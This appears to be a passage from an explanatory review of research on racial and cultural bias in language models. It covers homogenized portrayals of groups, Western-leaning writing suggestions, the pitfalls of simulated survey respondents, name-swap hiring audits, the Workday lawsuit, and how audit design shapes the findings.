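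Texts about Black Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations, a unit based on how much the similarity scores vary overall. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans, but only 0.04 for women compared with men. A difference of 0.33 means that a random pair of texts about Black Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

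The racial result held under seven ways of measuring similarity. Shared topics explain part of it, since GPT-3.5 wrote about hardship more often when the character belonged to a minority. But texts about minority characters were still more alike when the researchers compared only texts about hardship, or only the rest. The study covers one old model and very short texts, and its prompts always stated the group. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that writers rarely use the label "White American".

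Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson measured how much less varied models' answers are than real people's. They asked 3,200 Americans open questions, such as what it is like to be a member of their group or what they think about immigration. Some participants answered as themselves and others as if they belonged to another group. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered each question 100 times in the role of each of 16 identities.

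The models' answers were less varied than the human ones for nearly every identity, including White men. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three. The flattening therefore isn't limited to minorities, although Wang and her co-authors argue that it does more harm to groups already portrayed as one-dimensional.

They also tested for misportrayal, meaning answers closer to what outsiders imagine than to what members of a group write. They reasoned that text containing the words "a Black woman" is often about Black women and not by them. The racial results did not follow the expected pattern. On the question about life in America, the models misportrayed White people most clearly among racial groups, in 23 of 24 comparisons. The researchers suggest that White people seldom write about being White, so outsiders supply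 much of the text that mentions it. The models also portrayed non-binary people and people with impaired vision poorly. When GPT-4 took the role of someone with impaired vision, it answered a question about immigration by explaining that it could not see the crowds at the border.

### Writing suggestions in India and the United States

Models can also change what their users write. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, a favourite festival and a public figure, and wrote an email asking a boss for leave. About half received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, like the grey text that completes a sentence in an email program.

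GPT-4o's first suggestion to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. Most participants ignored these suggestions. Almost the same share of Indian essays were about Christmas without suggestions (3 of 24) as with them (5 of 36). The number about sushi rose from none to three. The share of Indians who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54% to 44%, but the groups are too small to rule out chance.

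Style changed more than subject. Suggestions raised the average similarity between Indian and American essays from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical. A simple classifier identified the writer's country for 90.6% of essays without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, which mention no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, compared with the 55% it would have scored by always guessing "Indian". Corrected grammar does not explain the change, because suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries. The content also became less detailed. Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with suggestions wrote more generally about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

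Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the model's suggestions pulled Indian writing towards American style. With suggestions, Indian essays moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American essays, while American essays moved 0.12 closer to unaided Indian ones. Both effects are small. The Indian participants also took more of their text from the model (53% against 42%), so it had more opportunity to change their essays. Suggestions also made essays more alike within each country. These results are consistent with the suggestions pulling writing towards the model's own style, which is nearer to American writing than to Indian. The statistical tests also overstate the certainty of the results, because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent when only 118 people wrote them.

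GPT-4o did switch to Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context. Its bias was in its starting assumption, which Indian users had to correct. They edited suggestions more often than Americans did, and each accepted suggestion sped up their writing less.

### What newer models write

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) tested ten newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They collected 44 story prompts from a Reddit forum, along with stories people had posted in reply, and had each model write stories from the same prompts. Readers in India and Nigeria saw one story and chose which of two others had the more similar plot. When a model had written the first story, and the other two were by a different model and a person, readers chose the model's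 story 91% of the time.

An automated version of the test covered far more stories. When the first story was by a person, the test matched it with the other human story rather than a model's only 31% of the time. Human stories were therefore usually closer to a model's story than to each other. This would be expected if models write something like the average story, because an average is closer to most members of a group than they are to one another.

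Some researchers think the evidence of uniformity is overstated. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier paper compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Any two answers to the same prompt will have something in common, whoever writes them. With a fairer comparison, much of the effect disappeared, though some remained. The objection does not apply to Thennal and Hatzel, who compared people's and models' answers to the same prompts.

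Neither study compared racial groups, but *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) did. It had three models summarize interviews in which people told their life stories. One small Llama model preserved the meaning of White men's accounts better than that of Black men's and women's. In a larger Llama, the significant difference was between White men and White women. So current models clearly write less varied stories than people do, but the evidence that they flatten minorities more than White people still comes mainly from GPT-3.5.

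### Simulated survey respondents

Uniform output is especially harmful when people use it as data. Anyone with a chat assistant can ask it to answer a questionnaire as a 45-year-old Black woman from Ohio, then repeat the request for hundreds of other invented people. The political scientist Lisa Argyle and her colleagues argued for using such simulated respondents in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They gave a model the demographic details of real survey participants, and its answers reproduced overall patterns in American political surveys. The method is cheap and quick, and it spares people from distressing questions. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that simulations have also predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did.

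*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) argues against using simulated answers in place of real ones. The researchers had ChatGPT play many different people and rate how warmly each felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings came close to those in the American National Election Study, a large survey of real voters, so a user who checked only the averages would have seen no problem. But the simulated answers varied too little, and regressions on them gave different results from regressions on the real data.

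Newer tests have mostly strengthened the case against:

- Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.
- A companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.
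- Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large election survey. The models were weak on subgroups and very sensitive to the wording of the prompt.
- *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scored 37 models on how closely their answers resembled real survey data. The best scored 0.81. A simple statistical method that drew on other people's answers scored 0.82, and the same people's real answers scored 0.89.

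FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes an earlier test by the polling company Verasight that measured the subgroup errors. They averaged about 8 percentage points across the main groups. On disapproval of Donald Trump, they reached 15 points for some key groups, such as Black respondents, and errors for Pacific Islanders reached 30 points. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result, but Pew's findings are consistent with it.

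The first proponents have also become more careful. In *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) urge social scientists to validate a model's output before drawing conclusions from it. *Plausible but Not Valid* still accepts simulated respondents for a pilot study that needs only the direction of an effect, but advises against using them to calculate how many people a real survey needs.

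### How too little variety creates a finding

Suppose the manager in the housing office has no time for a survey. The manager asks a model to answer as 200 Black tenants and 200 White tenants, rating their satisfaction with repairs from 1 to 5. The two averages differ by 0.1. To judge whether that could be luck, an analyst divides it by its standard error, which depends on the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average:

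test statistic = difference ÷ √(SD²/200 + SD²/200)

With 200 people in each group, the denominator of the test statistic is one tenth of the SD. If real tenants' answers have an SD of 1.0, a difference of 0.1 between the groups gives a test statistic of 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1.0. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 32% of the time, so the manager can't count it as significant. If the model's answers vary less, with an SD of 0.4, the same difference gives a test statistic of 0.1 ÷ 0.04 = 2.5. The probability falls to about 1.3%, and the difference counts as significant.

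To get a test statistic of 2.5 from real tenants with the same difference between groups, the manager would need to interview 1,250 people in each group. Simulated respondents cost almost nothing, so the manager could ask for 2,000 per group, which would raise the statistic to 7.9. The arithmetic is correct in every case, but the test shows only that the model answers differently when it simulates Black and White tenants. The manager will take the result as a difference between real tenants.

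The exaggerated group differences that Pew found make the problem worse, because they increase the numerator while the lack of variety shrinks the denominator. A stereotype about which tenants complain would then look like a strong statistical result. The same arithmetic explains the advice about planning a survey, since someone who takes 0.4 as the true SD will recruit less than a sixth of the people they need.

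### Whether variety can be restored

Defenders of these tools reply that the missing variety comes from settings and instructions. The simplest setting is temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson raised GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.4. At 1.4 the model was writing nonsense, and its answers still varied less than human ones on three of four measures. Thennal and Hatzel found that temperature made an appreciable difference only in a version of one model that had not yet been trained on people's preferences between answers. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) found that none of 34 models, alone or in combination, varied as much as people do when listing words that begin with a given letter.

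Prompting has worked better, though unevenly. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, then picks among them at random according to those probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised measured variety. But when Thennal and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories and asked for one as different as possible, the new stories still resembled each other more than they resembled human ones. The two results are compatible, because a prompt can add variety and still leave a model's writing much less varied than that of human writers.

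Giving models more information about each person they simulate helps. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, which usually brought the answers closer to what Black participants had written. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, used a 2010 experiment on how Koreans buy instant noodles. It was unpublished, so the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. Structured descriptions of each shopper improved the match with human choices, but asking the models to reason first made the match steadily worse. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) gave models some of each person's real survey answers. On all four scales tested, these models produced more varied answers than models given only demographic details.

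Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, has the best results. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that it can bring the variety of a model's answers closer to the right level, whether it starts too low or too high. Developers can also change post-training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods, including one designed to keep good but rare answers.

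Most non-experts can raise the temperature or reword a prompt, but few can fine-tune a model. They would also need answers from real people to know how much the simulated answers should vary and which opinions are missing. If the housing manager made the simulated ratings more random until their SD reached 1.0, the false finding would usually disappear, but the averages could still be wrong for both groups of tenants.

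## The case that models now favour minority applicants

Recent audits that change only the name on a job application usually find that models show no racial gap or slightly favour minority candidates. If models hold racial stereotypes, we would expect these candidates to do worse. The small preference is fairly well documented in tests that use names. Some auditors also conclude that developers have reversed an older bias, but the evidence for this is weaker because audits of the same 2023 model disagree about which group it favoured.

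### Fourteen models and matched names

Gao and colleagues, finance researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, took 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, alike except for their names. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model tested, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names, and seven significantly favoured Black names even after correction for multiple tests.

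The table gives the full results, with each gap as White minus Black in percentage points.

| Model | "Yes" overall | "Yes" to White name only | "Yes" to Black name only | Gap | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | no |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | no |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | no |
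| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | no |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | no |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | yes |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | yes |
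| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | yes |

The significance test ignores every pair in which both candidates got the same answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo, that leaves 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. The model approved only the White name in 953 of them and only the Black name in 443, so the gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12%. McNemar's test, the standard one for matched pairs, measures how far those 1,396 pairs depart from an even split:

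test statistic = (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For GPT-5.4-mini, which split 871 to 904, the statistic is only 0.58.

Names may still have affected GPT-5.4-mini's answers despite the lack of a gap. Its answer differed when the name changed in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4% of the total, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The differences went both ways and nearly cancelled out. Some may be noise, because a model can give different answers to identical requests, and some may come from features of particular names unrelated to race.

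The gap for GPT-3.5-turbo is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among large American employers, but those employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91%. It approved about 92% of applicants with White names and 90% of those with Black names, which is a small relative difference. The relative difference is larger for rejection rates, which were roughly 8% and 10%.

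The format also limits what the results show about real hiring. Gao and colleagues allowed only a one-word answer and switched off GPT-5.4-mini's ability to reason before answering. An employer would probably supply more context and ask for a longer answer, which could change the gap. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which realistic context produced gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Many of the commercial models in the table are also cheaper, faster versions, and the newest dates from April 2026.

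### Audits that used fuller applications

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) obtained real applications for teaching posts from a large Texas school district and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They gave a model the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview. The model then summarised the candidate and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

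The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and other direct signs of identity. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral generally rated the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the White ones, though the gaps were smaller for Mistral's models. GPT-3.5's gaps were about average, and it still favoured minority candidates when the researchers reworded the prompt or left out the interview. It also favoured them when it was not asked for a written summary, which is some evidence that the preference does not depend on the model writing out an assessment first. Moving the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia did not change the pattern.

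The study later appeared in *Behavioral Science & Policy* as *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, in which Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) say the models slightly favoured minority applicants. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a summary from the study's funder, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, reports that the study covered 11 models and that the differences were often just a few percentage points.

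Other audits have found little or no gap. Vohra and Ravikiran found none in hiring. Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people in 24 situations for *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. Being chosen was good in half of the situations, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and bad in the other half, such as a layoff or an eviction. Each person had a name and a line stating their ethnicity, and Rozado repeated every choice with these labels swapped.

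Most models showed no significant ethnic gap in the good situations, and none did in the bad ones. Across all the models, White candidates were chosen very slightly less often in the good situations, but this difference disappeared when Rozado removed the line stating ethnicity. The order of the candidates mattered much more. In the version that varied gender, the models chose the first person listed 57.2% of the time in the good situations.

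Rozado's result for names alone may be partly due to the names being weak cues to race or ethnicity, because they were the 200 most common in each group. Gao and colleagues instead used names known to be distinctively Black or White. Rozado also had language models write the application letters and medical reports, which may lack cues found in real documents.

### When men and women differ

An audit that combines men and women can miss a racial gap. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. Compared with similar White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. A Black name therefore raised a woman's score by 0.16 points and lowered a man's by 0.30. Across both genders, a Black name lowered the average score by 0.07 points,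 which was not significant at the 5% level.

Differences this small can still affect who gets an interview, because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. An average drop of 0.30 could mean that six in every hundred Black men lost five points and the rest lost nothing, and some of those six would fall below the employer's cut-off. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of the candidates reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than similar White men, and Black women were 1.7 points more likely.

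The final study appeared in the journal PNAS Nexus in 2025 and covered four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' own summary, all five models favoured women and most penalized Black men. This appears to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that no model since 2024 significantly favours White names, but they report a single racial gap per model for men and women together, so a preference for Black women could hide a penalty for Black men.

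The audits disagree most clearly about GPT-3.5. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured White names and men. Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured minorities and women, and An and colleagues found that it favoured women but penalized Black men. The studies used different applications and answer formats, and perhaps different versions of the model. GPT-3.5-turbo is the only older model that Gao and colleagues tested, so their case for a reversal depends on a result that the other two audits did not reproduce.

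Some evidence points the opposite way. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) reports that three audited models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time when ranking résumés, and never favoured Black men's names over White men's. Keita and colleagues describe these as embedding models. Such models do not write answers, so the result may not apply to chat assistants, but it does matter for employers whose software sorts résumés this way.

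### Post-training as the cause

The usual explanation for why models favour minority applicants is post-training. Swapping names on résumés is the best-known test for discrimination, so developers have good reason to remove any penalty against Black names, and their training may have overcorrected. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first shifted models from favouring White names to favouring Black ones, then towards neutrality as the methods improved. Gaebler and colleagues offer post-training as a hypothesis but say the cause is unclear.

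None of these audits ran the direct test, which would be to give the same résumés to one model before and after post-training. Gao and colleagues infer the cause from release dates, but the dates fit well only for OpenAI, whose models went from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. Meta released its two Llama models four months apart, yet the smaller one favoured Black names by 3.01 points and the larger one showed no significant gap. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, favoured Black names by 1.60 points, so not all developers have reached neutrality.

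Gao and colleagues also note that models favouring Black names tend to favour women, as you would expect if the same training caused both, but this pattern depends entirely on GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the twelve later models with figures for both race and gender, the correlation between the two gaps is close to zero. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, favoured women by 5.80 points, far more than any other model, but had no significant racial gap.

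Post-training remains a plausible cause. If it corrected only how models respond to names, that would fit Törnberg's finding that Black names raise hireability while AAVE lowers it. But pre-training could also contribute. Gao and colleagues took their names from the best-known studies of hiring discrimination, which people have discussed online for years. Newer models may have learned from those discussions to associate the names with unfair treatment.

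### The job advertisement and the decision

The wording of a job advertisement can change how strongly models favour minority applicants. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, tested this in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* with 20 pairs of advertisements. Both advertisements in a pair had the same job title, but one used inclusive wording, such as a commitment to equal opportunity, while the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style. Six small open models rated from 1 to 10 how well each job suited candidates who differed only in their stated race.

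| Candidate's stated race | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that "cultural fit" wording penalizes non-White candidates. The wording lowered non-White candidates' scores more than White candidates' scores. Across the six models together, this removed most of the large advantage non-White candidates had, but White candidates still had the lowest average. Only Mistral's model rated non-White candidates below White ones, by 1.27 points.

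The models may also have favoured Black candidates under inclusive wording because some of those advertisements welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds. The models had to judge how well the job suited the candidate, so a higher score for a Black candidate could reflect a reasonable reading of the advertisement.

In a second test, the models played the applicant and rated their own interest in the job. With "cultural fit" wording, interest averaged 6.88 for Black applicants and 7.42 for White applicants, so minority applicants did score lower here. When the prompt didn't specify a race, the average was 7.45, close to the White average. The models apparently treated White as the default, an example of normative output.

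These results may not hold for larger models or for real applications, which seldom state race and contain much more text. An and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on job postings with and without an equal-opportunity statement and found the same general pattern of scores. Their résumés signalled race through names and included a work history, which gave the model more information.

Which group a model favours can also depend on the decision. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 public résumés and made twelve versions of each, covering men and women from six racial or ethnic groups. They changed names, pronouns, affiliations and some descriptive phrases, but kept each candidate's past jobs, schooling and skills. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior expert.

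All five estimated higher salaries for men in both roles, by 1% to 2.8%. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a regular recruiter, estimated an average of $899 more for the male version. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the same model was 1.85 points more likely to call back women. The two findings conflict only in part, because the male and female résumés in the salary study also used different descriptions, such as "technical lead" and "people manager". Where names, honorifics and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for a third to three fifths of the salary gap.

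Racial differences in salary were less consistent across the models than the gender gap, and they are harder to interpret. When Keita and colleagues checked whether four models could identify the intended group, the models recognized at least 98.5% of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions but only 8% of the White ones. For the White versions, they usually answered that they could not tell. A comparison with the "White" version may therefore be closer to a comparison with someone of unknown race.

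### Whether favour is a wrong

Gao and colleagues consider a gap in either direction unfair, because a screener should treat applicants equally regardless of race. Rozado calls this principle individual fairness. The rival principle, group fairness, allows treating individuals differently when that makes outcomes more equal across groups.

On the second view, a penalty and a favour of the same size are not equivalent, because Black applicants already get fewer callbacks from human employers. A model that penalized them would add to that disadvantage, while one that favoured them by one point would offset about half of the gap that Kline and colleagues measured, if the favour went to the same applicants who were losing callbacks.

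Someone who holds the first view can reply that the applicant who loses out from the favour did nothing to cause the disadvantage. If Greg loses an interview because of his name, he has the same complaint Jamal would have. A name also reveals little about how disadvantaged an individual applicant is.

Supporters of group fairness also have reasons to distrust this preference for minority applicants. Employers did not choose it and applicants cannot see it. It varies from model to model, and An and colleagues' results suggest that it may not extend to Black men. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative reports that researchers caution against treating it as a "fairness fix". Kitahara and Yamaguchi take no position on the moral question but warn that favouring any group may create legal problems for American employers.

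Rozado recommends hiding signs of gender and ethnicity from the model wherever possible, while still monitoring the results for each group. Gaebler and colleagues point out a weakness in hiding only names. A model that never receives names will pass any audit that swaps them, but it may still respond to other signs of race in the application, such as dialect.

### The law and the Workday case

Legal tests of hiring software often compare real groups of applicants rather than matched names. New York City's Local Law 144, as Gaebler and colleagues explain, requires an independent auditor to report each group's selection rate as a share of the rate for the group selected most often. Federal guidance treats a ratio of 80% or lower as a warning sign. The gaps found by Gao and colleagues are all much smaller than that. Even Llama-3.1-8B approved White names about 93% as often as Black names.

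The two methods can also produce different results for the same model. When GPT-3.5 rated the original Texas applications, Black and Hispanic candidates received the top score more often than White candidates. With a cut-off one point lower, White candidates passed more often. The small sample made these comparisons imprecise, and the groups may have had different qualifications, so the researchers turned to matched versions of the applications.

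The main American lawsuit over AI screening is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued the software company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

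The current dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026, Workday objected to proposed classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which it said could include millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company also asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people with age claims, which the court had provisionally approved in 2025. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored them and that, as a software vendor, it made none of the hiring decisions.

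An experiment described by the University of Washington is relevant to the second argument. Its 528 participants showed little racial bias when they chose between job candidates on their own, but when a simulated AI gave them biased recommendations, their choices mirrored its bias. An employer who makes the final decision can therefore still pass on the software's bias.

The audits of chat models provide little evidence about whether Workday's software discriminates. The applicants are challenging three features that match résumés to jobs, score applications or find past applicants, and Workday says two companies built them and trained them on different data. The hearing on the class action is due in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

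## The case that the result depends on the test

Three audits of GPT-3.5 each reached a different conclusion about which applicants it favoured. Some researchers think such disagreements come largely from how auditors build their tests. An auditor must choose how to signal race, whether to show the model one candidate or several, and what kind of answer to ask for. If changing one choice can turn a penalty for a group into an advantage, an audit shows only how the model behaves under that test, and neither side of the dispute can generalize from it.

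### Rating, ranking and dividing money

The best-known evidence for this view is *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which studies charity rather than hiring. Lukk wrote 75 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on real campaigns from the fundraising site GoFundMe. Each request appeared under names that signalled one of four racial groups and one of two genders. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

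The ratings slightly favoured minorities. Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions below White claimants, equivalent to losing one place in every fifteen rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions lower, which could be chance, and Black claimants showed no penalty. Only Asian claimants therefore showed a clear reversal. The models always rated requests alone and ranked them together, so either the type of answer or the presence of competitors could explain the reversal.

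The money test had open and disguised versions. In an open test of race, four requests were identical except for the names, and most models gave each claimant $2,500. In a disguised test, the four claimants also had different stories. Each racial group appeared equally often with each story, so the effect of the stories should cancel out over many requests. The typical model split the money equally in all of the open tests but only 2% of the disguised ones. The average racial gap was $36 in the open tests and $121 in the disguised ones. Lukk concludes that open tests understate bias.

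Part of that rise may be noise. The $36 and $121 figures average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction, so payments that vary for any reason push the average up. If payments varied by $500 for reasons that balancing the stories didn't remove, chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly $50 with 120 disguised tests per model. The claimants' stories also mattered far more than their names. People whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused it.

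### An attempt to reproduce the reversal

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients need care most urgently). They took twelve invented profiles for each area from a public collection released with *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), and put the 40 names from the charity study on each one. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated single profiles, gave yes-or-no decisions on them, and ranked them four at a time. Including additional checks, the researchers made 40,726 requests to the models.

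The researchers planned 36 comparisons across three areas, three answer formats and four pairings (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White ones, and women against men). None was significant after correction for multiple tests. For the main test, which they specified before collecting data, they checked whether Black job applicants did better in ratings than in rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations.

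The table shows the hiring results for Black applicants. Each gap is the result for Black applicants minus the result for White applicants, so a positive gap favours Black applicants. The 95% interval is the range of gaps that a test at the usual 5% standard would not reject.

| Answer format | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
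| Ranking of four | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to +0.20 |

The yes-or-no result excludes a gap as large as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers, but that may not mean the models treat the groups equally. Each group received only 600 decisions, so a gap of 0.2 points amounts to about one decision. Names apparently almost never changed the answer. This could be because the models gave them no weight, or because few of the twelve profiles were borderline, where discrimination is easiest to detect.

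The ratings lean towards Black applicants. In lending, the gap was +0.045 points, and chance alone would produce one that large only about 0.2% of the time. When only one result out of 36 stands out, its probability must be below about 0.14% to survive the correction, so this result narrowly failed. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the pattern fits a small, consistent advantage, about half the size of the one in the charity study. The finding that none of the 36 results survived is therefore compatible with the small preference for minority applicants that several résumé audits report. When the researchers let two of the models reason before answering, the average advantage those models gave Black applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, but this was an exploratory check that covered only hiring.

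### What it takes to show that there is no gap

Finding no significant gap means little if the test was too weak to detect one, and the ranking test in hiring was weak at first. Its standard error was 0.09 positions, so if the models had really ranked Black applicants 0.067 positions lower, the study would have found a significant gap only about one time in nine.

Researchers can check a test's sensitivity by adding a gap of known size to the data and seeing whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but could not distinguish either from zero. The analysis would therefore have detected a large bias but might have missed one of the size in dispute.

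An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, then has to show that the true gap is smaller. In simplified form, the calculation is:

largest gap still plausible = size of the observed gap + 1.645 × standard error

If the result is below the margin, the researcher can rule out a gap as large as the margin, with a 5% risk of error. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from the charity study, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. In hiring, the largest plausible rating gap was 0.084 points, just inside the margin. For rankings it was about 0.17 positions, so the test failed. The researchers then collected five times as many rankings in all, which reduced the standard error to 0.027:

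0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 = 0.052 positions

This is below 0.067, so the larger sample passed. They disclose that they added the data after seeing the first result.

A more serious limit is that the ranking test compared Black and White applicants, while the charity study had found a ranking penalty for Asian claimants and none for Black ones. The test therefore doesn't rule out the penalty that prompted the study. The rankings for lending and triage were also too imprecise to exclude a gap of that size.

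Lukk also required a strict order and counted ties as invalid answers, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. When they ran the original charity requests on their five models, both effects pointed in the original direction, but neither was significant. The reversal may depend on the charity material or on not allowing ties. There is little evidence that it is a general feature of language models.

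### Order, answer format and arithmetic

The order of applicants had a detectable effect. In the disguised rankings, the first applicant listed gained 0.11 positions. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest difference between demographic groups. However, the two figures are too uncertain to show that order mattered more.

The direction of order effects varies. Rozado's models also tended to choose the first person listed, but Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found the opposite. They gave four open models pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly better qualified. All four models chose the stronger candidate more often when that résumé came second, and two chose it less than half the time when it came first. In tests with four résumés, the strongest candidate did best when listed last.

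An auditor can cancel an order effect by rotating the candidates, but an employer may not think to. If applicants appear in alphabetical order, a model that favors the last résumé also favors surnames such as Zhang over ones such as Adams, even if it has no preference between ethnic groups.

The answer format also determines how much an audit can detect. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but the model still recommended every version of the résumé for the shortlist. A yes-or-no audit of that model could therefore miss a racial penalty as large as the one for three missing qualifications, though the full penalty would count against candidates if an employer ranked them by score.

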